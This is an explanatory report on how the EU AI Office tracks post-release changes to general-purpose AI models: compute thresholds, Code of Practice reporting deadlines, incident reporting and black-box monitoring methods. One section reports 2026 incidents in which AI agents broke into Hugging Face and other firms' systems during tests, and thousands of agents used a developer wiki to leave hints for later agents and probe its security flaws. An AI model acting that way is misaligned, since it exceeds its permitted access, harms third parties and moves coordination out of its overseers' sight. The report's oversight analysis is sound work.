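# Staffing the EU AI Office to monitor changes in general-purpose AI models

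## The AI Office and what counts as a change to a model

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and implements the rules on general-purpose AI models in the EU's 2024 AI Act. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can each do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The companies that supply the models usually keep changing them after release. They train a model further, compress it so that it costs less to run, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and they don't always announce these changes. The Office's small staff in Brussels has to keep track of them, and its workload depends first on what legally counts as a change and what counts as a new model.

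### The Office and its timetable

According to the OECD's register of AI policies, the Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, about half a year before the AI Act entered into force. The Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy, rather than a separate agency (see the law firm Soulier Avocats' briefing, *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*). Its staff are Commission staff, and the Commission issues fines and other formal decisions against companies.

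The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units and two advisers. Two of the units do most of the supervision of models. Regulation and Compliance coordinates how the Act is applied across the member states and, in the 2024 design that Soulier Avocats describes, handles investigations and sanctions. AI Safety (unit A3) identifies the systemic risks of the most capable models and possible ways to limit them. It has over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The other four units cover research in AI and robotics, innovation policy, uses of AI for the public good, and health and life science. One adviser handles international affairs. The other, the Lead Scientific Adviser, is the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency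 rules*. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, outside the Office's hierarchy, can formally alert the Commission about a particular model.

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and the Office worked with companies informally. Its powers to demand information, test models, order corrections and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, and the first formal requests for information went out on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments in 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and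 August 2028, but enforcement against model providers began on schedule, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

### Which models the rules cover

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream systems. A company cannot reliably tell from that wording whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a numerical threshold, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total used in training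 is known as training compute. Training a model of one billion parameters on a large body of data takes roughly 10^23 operations.

The compute threshold is only an indicator. A model trained with 10^24 operations exceeds it, but the rules don't cover that model if all it can do is transcribe speech. They do cover a model below the threshold that turns out to be broadly capable.

Models with systemic risk form a much smaller class with heavier duties. Systemic risk is, in short, a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The European Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to this class once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations, a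 hundred times the first threshold. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. Safeguards are not grounds for contesting it, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, and the provider still has to manage it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

Both thresholds can change. The Commission interprets "most advanced" as a level that changes as the field advances. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

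Companies now spend a good deal of compute after the first training run, so it matters which compute they have to count. Under the guidelines, compute generally counts if it contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It leaves out compute spent on testing, on experiments that taught its engineers something but fed nothing into the model, and on training any larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from. Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent.

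### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, and the voluntary Code of Practice details how providers can meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states' AI Board then confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

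In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced before the first list came out that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed, and none of them was on the Commission's September list.

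Companies that refuse to sign the Code are still bound by the Act. They have to explain how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's line by line. The European Commission has also warned them to expect more requests for information, "including about modifications made to general-purpose AI models throughout their entire lifecycle". For signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the Code. The Office's information about model changes therefore differs in quality between signatories and non-signatories, and following non-signatories' changes will take more staff time.

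### Kinds of change, and who can see them

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Some changes to a model alter these weights. A new large training run produces a new set and costs far more than the other changes described here. Further training adjusts the existing weights, either with new examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). It can add skills and change what the model will refuse to do. In distillation, a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In compression, it stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on less hardware, usually with some loss of quality.

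Other changes leave the weights unchanged. A provider can loosen or tighten the filters that screen requests and answers, or rewrite the system instructions, which the model receives before each conversation. It can connect the model to tools, such as web search, a place to run code, or the controls of a computer. It can also let the model use more computing power when it runs, so that the model reasons at greater length or makes many attempts and keeps the best. A model that fails a task with little computing power may succeed with more, even though its weights are the same.

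| Change | New weights? | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| New large training run | Yes | Usually a new name and an announcement |
| Further training | Yes | A new version label, if the provider issues one; otherwise only different answers |
| Distillation or compression | Yes | Perhaps a lower price or faster replies |
| Safeguards or system instructions | No | More or fewer refusals; the wording itself only where the provider publishes it |
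| New tools | No | Usually obvious, since providers advertise them |
| More computing at the time of use | No | A setting or a longer wait, but seldom the budget behind it |

When a model's weights are public, an outsider can compare two files and establish that they differ. Most of the leading models are available only as online services, where users can see only the model's answers. These vary between attempts even when the model has not changed, so a single odd answer is not evidence of a change.

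The AI Office sees what any user sees, plus whatever providers notify or report to it and whatever it requests. Without a report or a request, it cannot tell whether a possible shift in a model's behaviour comes from unannounced further training, a compressed version of the model or a rewritten set of instructions.

Tools and system instructions are strictly part of the AI system built around a model, not the model itself. According to Mondaq, the Office also supervises these systems when the company that made the model runs the product, along with AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When an unrelated company adds its own tools to somebody else's model, national authorities generally supervise the resulting system.

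### When an updated model is still the same model

Suppose a provider releases a model in March and by November has retrained it four times, doubled its programming skill and given it control of a web browser. Under the European Commission's reading, it is still the same model that was released in March.

Under paragraphs 22 to 24 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins when its "large pre-training run" begins, meaning the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider, or a contractor acting on its behalf, does to the model after that point belongs to the same lifecycle, whether or not the model is already on the market. The Commission chose to understand "model" broadly because companies distil, compress and merge models in such quick succession that nobody could reliably say where one ends and the next begins.

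An update therefore does not put a new model on the market, and the provider's existing duties continue rather than starting again. Throughout the model's life, the provider must keep the technical documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy. For a model with systemic risk, it must also continuously assess and limit the risks, which can mean light measures at all times and thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions. In the Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories likewise accept that evaluations are integral "along the entire model lifecycle" and that they should keep checking whether their safeguards work.

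Further training can still move a model into the class with systemic risk. If a provider pre-trains a model with 0.8 x 10^25 operations and later adds 0.3 x 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 x 10^25 exceeds the threshold and the provider must notify the Commission. It remains the same model, but the provider now has heavier duties. The Commission therefore expects providers just below the threshold to keep counting operations after release. A provider that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk must also notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

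The rule is hardest to apply to distillation. A small model that a provider derives from its own large one looks like later development of the large one, and so like the same model. But if the small model goes through its own large pre-training run, it would begin a new lifecycle, and it might fall below the 10^25 threshold because the parent's compute does not count. The guidelines offer no test for telling these two cases apart, even though the distinction could determine whether the small model is above the threshold.

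### The one-third rule for other companies

When another company modifies a model, the Commission regards this downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For a model trained with 3.0 x 10^25 operations, the line is

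3.0 x 10^25 / 3 = 1.0 x 10^25.

A company that retrains this model with 0.9 x 10^25 operations takes on no provider duties. If it uses 1.2 x 10^25, it becomes a provider, and because the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The company must notify the Commission and assess and limit the risks, but its documentation need cover only the modification. If the original provider retrained the model with 1.2 x 10^25 operations, or five times that, the result would still count as the same model.

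The modifier often will not know how much compute was used to train the original model, since many providers do not disclose it. If the modifier cannot estimate the figure either, the threshold is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 x 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. For an original model trained with 3.0 x 10^25, a company that does not know the figure therefore faces a threshold three times lower than one that does. Even a known figure is imprecise, because an error of 30 per cent is allowed. If the reported figure is 3.0 x 10^25, the actual figure could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 x 10^25, which puts the true threshold between 0.7 and 1.3 x 10^25.

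The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, not a fixed amount, so that it treats large and small models alike. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so training a large model on a batch of new data takes more compute than training a small one on it. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Its guidelines present the threshold as a sign of significant change, while its question-and-answer page presents it as the test itself. The difference could matter for a company that strips out a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning. The company would fall far below the compute threshold, but it would arguably still be a provider if the test is whether the model has changed significantly.

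It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many companies fine-tune a model through the original provider's online service and never hold the weights. The Commission decides such cases one by one, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Whether the broad reading is the right one

In April 2025 the AI Office (2025) consulted on a draft under which a provider's own modifications, including fine-tuning, could create a new model. The Commission had dropped that possibility by July. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, summarizes the final position on a provider's own later development as "never a new model".

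There are good reasons for the switch. Training compute is a poor measure of the risk from most of the changes in the table above. Removing a filter or letting a model control a computer takes no training compute, yet either could raise the risk more than a month of further training would. If new duties had applied only to updates that used more than a third of the original model's training compute, a provider could also have avoided them by splitting a large update into four smaller ones. Under the current rule, one company stays responsible throughout, and the duty to manage risk covers every change, however small. Providers also don't have to prepare a new file for each minor release, which the Office would then have to read.

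The Commission's reasoning for the one-third rule is in tension with the same-model rule. The Commission expects a model modified on that scale to present "significantly different systemic risk" from the original. If so, the risk differs no matter who modified the model. According to the guidelines, the original provider can assess its own plans but cannot reasonably foresee what others will do to its model. That explains why others need duties of their own, but it does not show that a provider's old risk assessment still fits a model it has since rebuilt. Much therefore depends on whether the provider actually reassesses the risk.

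When a duty is continuous rather than triggered by a new model, the AI Office also has no clear event to log, date and ask about, and no obvious point at which a provider is late. The Office can't count models by product name, because two names can refer to what is legally one model, and a provider can keep an old name for a newly trained model. It has to track pre-training runs instead, which happen out of sight. The transition period also complicates supervision. It covers models released before August 2025 "throughout their entire lifecycle", so on a plain reading, a provider that released a model in early 2025 and has heavily retrained it since still has until August 2027 to comply.

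On balance, the broad reading seems better for safety, since the draft's approach would have singled out the large retrainings that companies tend to announce anyway. But the broad reading relies almost entirely on what providers report between releases.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But they set out how the Commission will enforce it, so a revision would matter. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) suggests that there has been one, dating the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another. However, it describes the content of the 2025 text, and the first date looks like an error of exactly one year. In May 2026, the European Commission's page showed a single publication, dated 18 July 2025, which rules out a new version in April, though not strictly one in July. The 2025 text most likely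 still applies. The threshold review could change its effect without any redrafting, because the substitute figure for modifiers of models with systemic risk is defined as a third of the compute threshold, whatever that is at the time.

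## What providers must report when a model changes

Between releases, the AI Office learns of most changes from documents that the provider writes. The AI Act directly requires a few of these documents. The others come from the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specifies what each must contain and when it is due. As an example, a fictional company has signed the Code, is training its first model with systemic risk, and plans to release it on Monday 1 February 2027.

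### Before release

The company must first notify the Commission. Article 52(1) of the Act gives a provider two weeks from when its model passes 10^25 training operations, or from when it knows the model will. If the company works out on 5 October 2026 that its training run will pass this threshold, it has until 19 October to notify. The Office then knows about the model more than three months before release. The Office won't get a second notice when the company retrains the model, because it is still legally the same model.

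Under the Code, the company must next confirm its Framework, the document on how it assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. It must do so within four weeks of the notice, here by 16 November, and at least two weeks before release. The Framework is confirmed once it has passed the company's own approval procedure. The company must then give the Office unredacted access within five business days of that approval, by 23 November at the latest.

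In the Framework, the company tells the Office how it intends to watch for changes. It lists the trigger points at which it will run lighter evaluations and explains why it chose them. It also defines risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards, and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. For example, in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, one tier begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours.

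The company must reassess its Framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously weakened the Framework or the company's adherence to it. The reassessment must record any times the company broke its own rules, and why. If the company then updates the Framework, it must give the Office access within five business days, along with a changelog that explains the changes. But the Code does not require the company to send the reassessment, so a company that broke its own rules and did not update the Framework could keep that finding to itself until the Office asked for it.

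The Model Report is the most informative of these documents. In it, the company argues that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and supplies its evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company also describes the versions on the market, provides the system instructions, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, all of which help the Office follow later changes. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for acceptable risk would no longer hold.

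The company must give the Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can do this on release day and doesn't have to wait for a reply. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, here by 22 February. In that case it must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any developments that affect the wider risks.

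### Checks after release

Once the model is on the market, most of the checking happens inside the company. Measure 1.2 of the Code requires lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at "appropriate trigger points" throughout the model's life. A company can define these points by the time elapsed, the compute used, the stage of development, who has access, or what the model can connect to. METR's template places one at each doubling of effective compute, one after each phase of further training, and one before the model gets new tools. The Code sets no minimum number, so a company could space its trigger points much more widely than the template does if it gave reasons in its Framework.

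The company keeps the results, and the Office sees them only if they lead to an updated Model Report or if the Office asks for them. The Framework's list of trigger points is therefore useful to the Office mainly as a guide to what it can ask about and when.

Measure 3.5 adds monitoring after release, which the company uses to judge whether its Model Report is still accurate. The company gathers information about what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has in use. The Code's examples include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find flaws, and checking public forums and known malware for patterns of use. If the company runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

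### When the Model Report needs an update

Under the central test, in Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the systemic risks "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities "through further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the earlier evaluations were misleading. The list does not name loosened safeguards, although they are among the reasons for reassessing the Framework. The general test would still cover them if they undermined the provider's case.

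The deadline depends on how the change came about. If the provider changes the model on purpose, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. It can reuse any parts of its earlier assessment that still fit. If it discovers a problem after release, such as users finding a way of prompting the model that makes it far better at hacking, it should update the report "within a reasonable amount of time". The assessment then has no fixed deadline, but once the provider approves the update, it has five business days to give the Office access.

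A separate duty follows the calendar. For its most capable models on the market, a provider must give the Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities, its tendencies and its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
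- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

### A new tool and a retraining in month four

On Monday 3 May 2027, in the fourth month after release, the fictional company finishes retraining its model on programming tasks. It also wants to let the model run code on a remote computer. Both steps are trigger points in its Framework, so it runs its lighter evaluations. What happens next depends on whether the company decides the change materially undermines its case for acceptable risk.

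| Date in 2027 | If the company judges the change material | If it judges the change immaterial |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Lighter evaluations; the Office receives nothing | The same |
| 10 May | Full evaluations continue; the Office receives nothing | The changed model goes on the market; the Office receives nothing |
| 4 June | The company approves its updated Model Report | Nothing further |
| 7 June | The changed model goes on the market | Nothing further |
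| 11 June | Deadline for giving the Office the updated report | Nothing further |
| 1 August | Nothing due; the next six-monthly update is due in December | The six-monthly update is due, unless an exception applies |

The left-hand column assumes the full evaluations take 20 business days, the minimum that the Code gives as appropriate for most risks and methods. Even then, the Office may not see the updated report until four days after the public gets the changed model. If the Office allows the extra 15 business days, it may have only the interim report until the full evidence arrives on 2 July, 25 days after release.

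In the right-hand column, 83 days pass between release and the first document that mentions the change. The company can't use the first exception to skip the August update, because that exception applies only if nothing has changed, and a new tool changes the model's affordances. It could use the second exception if it planned to release a more capable model before the end of August. The Office would then have to infer the May change from the new model's report, which must describe how that model differs from the company's others.

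The example also shows that a company has an incentive to judge its change immaterial, because it can then release the change four weeks earlier and save the cost of a full assessment.

### Models that count as similarly safe

Many new versions are weaker or cheaper variants of a model the provider has already assessed. Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the provider's work for these versions by letting it compare them, one risk at a time, with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with its Model Report already submitted to the Office. The provider must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

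The new version passes if the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference between the two models would materially increase the risk. The provider must justify this comparison in the Model Report. A version that passes for every identified risk needs no six-monthly update, independent external evaluation or public summary of its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

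This arrangement saves the Office from reading near-identical reports. Its weakness is that providers may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that they think add no material risk. The appendix does not stop a provider from using last year's similarly safe version as this year's reference, provided that version has completed the full assessment. The small increases could add up to a large one over several generations.

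### Serious incidents

Incident reports can also reveal that a model has changed. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines in days. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and the provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

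| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

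The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must explain the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, so the Office could learn from it that a filter had changed weeks earlier. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

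Security incidents in 2026 tested how clear the reporting duty is. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents running on its models were responsible and had broken in during an internal evaluation, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act did require a report of the Hugging Face break-in but may not require one for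 future incidents.

One episode fits the categories less well. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026). The consultant Bas Hennis doubts that it meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026).

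OpenAI nevertheless filed a report on the wiki incident. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but did not say when the report had arrived. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, named after the code-distribution service RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). The Office already knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI failed to file a required report on the RubyGems incident or filed one on the wiki incident that the rules did not require.

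The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Providers must take near misses into account when they assess risks, and a near miss can be grounds for updating a Model Report. But providers have no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own, so if a retrained model almost causes a breach, the Office may not hear of it.

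OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such internal tests because it exempts research.

### Who decides what is material

The provider makes the first judgement about both incidents and updates, because it has the weights, the evaluation results and the usage data, and because the Office could not read a report on every adjustment to every model. The Code limits the provider's freedom by requiring it to define measurable risk tiers in advance. The provider can still rewrite the tiers, but the Office would see the new version and the changelog.

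The provider also chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that commercial interests could make providers less cautious. The fictional company, for example, saves four weeks by calling its change immaterial. When a provider decides that a change is immaterial, it sends the Office nothing, so the Office does not know that there is a decision to review.

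Small changes make the problem worse. Suppose a model's Model Report records a score of 40 per cent on a test of hacking skill, and the provider treats a gain of less than five points as immaterial. Monthly updates then raise the score by two points each. No update is material if the provider compares it with the previous month's model, but the third is material if compared with the Model Report, because the score has reached 46 per cent.

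The second comparison fits the text better. The test in Measure 7.6 is whether something has undermined the justification in the report, and that justification stays fixed until the provider updates it. The provider must also build a safety margin into its original decision, partly to allow for later improvements, and describe the margin in the report. The Office could therefore ask how much of the margin a series of small updates has used up. However, the Code contains no explicit statement that changes add up, and it doesn't require a running total. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, exists to make the Code's application consistent and could settle the point. Until it does, careful providers could reach different answers on the same updates.

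Providers hold a better record of changes. Under the Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), signatories update their technical documentation for new versions of a model and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model's release. The Office gets this documentation only on request, and it must give a legal basis and purpose for each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary.

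Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, must still give the two-week notice and report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Office can request their documentation. But they have not committed to send a Model Report, update it every six months or meet the deadlines that the Code sets in days. Because each can show compliance in its own way, two such companies could describe the same kind of retraining in documents with different headings, tests and dates, and the Office's staff would have to work out whether the risks were comparable.

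### The burden of frequent reports

While the Code was being drafted, industry groups argued that it required too much paperwork. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to a proposal that companies report every six months on whether their Frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. It called this "not risk-based" and said it would take safety engineers away from research to produce "redundant documentation". It called for updates only after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". Twelve European digital associations later complained that the reporting duties in the third draft were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

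More reports would help the Office only if its staff had time to read them. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. If each provider had one top model and used no exceptions, the Office would receive 10 to 30 long technical documents a year from six-monthly updates alone. In the same statement, the chairs described the Office's staff as excellent but few, and constantly facing urgent deadlines.

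The final text includes much of what the critics wanted. The Framework reassessment became annual, and the six-monthly duty now covers only a provider's most capable models, with an exception for those that have not changed. The complaint about redundant documents is weak against the remaining requirements. An entirely event-based system would also remove the only regular report that doesn't depend on the provider first deciding that a change is material. If the fictional company misjudged its May retraining, the August update would be the Office's first chance to notice.

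### How well companies' documents meet the standard

No public study from 2026 appears to score companies' Frameworks and Model Reports against the final Code. Outsiders would struggle to do one because only the Office is sure to get the full documents. Providers have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or limit systemic risks, and they don't have to publish any for similarly safe models.

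The closest evidence comes from what companies publish voluntarily. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched the safety measures in the Code's third draft, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. This suggests that few of the measures were entirely new to the industry, but a matching passage does not show that a company does what it describes, and the study did not test legal compliance.

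A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), was more critical. It scored 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria, taken partly from older safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. The study acknowledged that this may be natural in such a young field, but it found the commitments so vague that a reader often could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists.

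If a provider promises in its Framework to reassess a model after "significant" improvements but gives no number, the Office can't easily show that the provider should have updated its report. The Code's requirement of measurable risk tiers should help, but its requirement of "state-of-the-art" methods brings back some of the vagueness. As The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art or how to resolve competing claims about it. A provider and the Office could therefore disagree about whether the evaluation behind a report was good enough, even if they agree on every deadline.

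## Detecting unreported changes and choosing which to examine

The AI Office can learn of unreported changes by querying a provider's public service and comparing the answers over time, or by hearing from people who notice a difference. These methods will find more changes than its staff can examine, so it also needs a way to choose among them.

### How outside monitoring works

Anyone who can use a model can monitor it without seeing its weights. The method, known as black-box monitoring, has four steps:

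1. Fix a set of prompts and settings.
2. Send each prompt many times, because a model's answers vary, and keep the answers as a reference.
3. Send the same prompts again on a schedule, such as once a day.
4. Compare the new answers with the reference, and raise an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose a monitor asks a model 50 times to pick a number from one to ten, and the model picks seven 30 times. A month later it picks seven only 15 times. To see whether the drop could be luck, the monitor mixes all 100 answers, deals them at random into two piles of 50, and repeats the shuffle thousands of times. Fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles produce as large a gap between the piles in the number of sevens, so something has probably changed.

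*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one of its eight tasks, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The prompt told GPT-4 to reason step by step, but the June version skipped the reasoning and called almost every number composite. Half of the numbers were prime, so answering this way gives a score of about 50 per cent, and the drop does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic. OpenAI had labelled the two versions by date, so the change was not hidden. Later researchers looked for cheaper tests that would also work when a model changes under the same label.

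Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared longer answers. They had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia about ten times each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions where both had the same token, which is a word or a piece of one. The distance between two sets of answers, A and B, is then

average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B.

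If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and the distance is close to zero. With false alarms held to 5 per cent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked (altered to put a hidden statistical mark in their text). It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code with prompts unrelated to code.

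Some services also return the probabilities behind an answer, which contain far more information than the answer itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These figures fluctuate slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23 per cent of the services the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, return the probabilities.

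*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes another method from the same group, which needs only the model's answers. The model is set to write its most probable token every time, so most prompts always produce the same first word. For a few prompts, two words are practically tied and the answer alternates between them. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie. The monitor finds such prompts by trial and error, records 50 answers to each, and then sends five of these prompts three times each at every check. If two words are evenly tied, three requests give the same word by chance one time in four, and all five prompts do so about once in 1,000 checks ((1/4)^5 = 1/1,024).

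In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used questions with a short list of possible answers, like the number example above. They tested 16 models in all 240 combinations of one posing as another, and detected most of the swaps with 250 requests each.

| Study | What it compares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 50 tokens of text | Under $1 per test |
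| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | The first word | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Miao and colleagues, 2026 | Choices from a short list | $0.003 to $0.048 per test |

At such prices the Office could check 100 services every hour for a few hundred dollars a year, or somewhat more for the most expensive models. The staff time spent on alarms costs more. If the Office checked 50 services a day and accepted a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would get about 900 false alarms a year (50 × 365 × 0.05). At a rate of one in 10,000 it would get about two, but it would miss more small changes.

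### What monitors have found

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one company) every hour. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The 2026 method found 8 lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of these in its changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of this evidence comes from companies that host other developers' models, so it is a weaker guide to how often the leading developers change their own.

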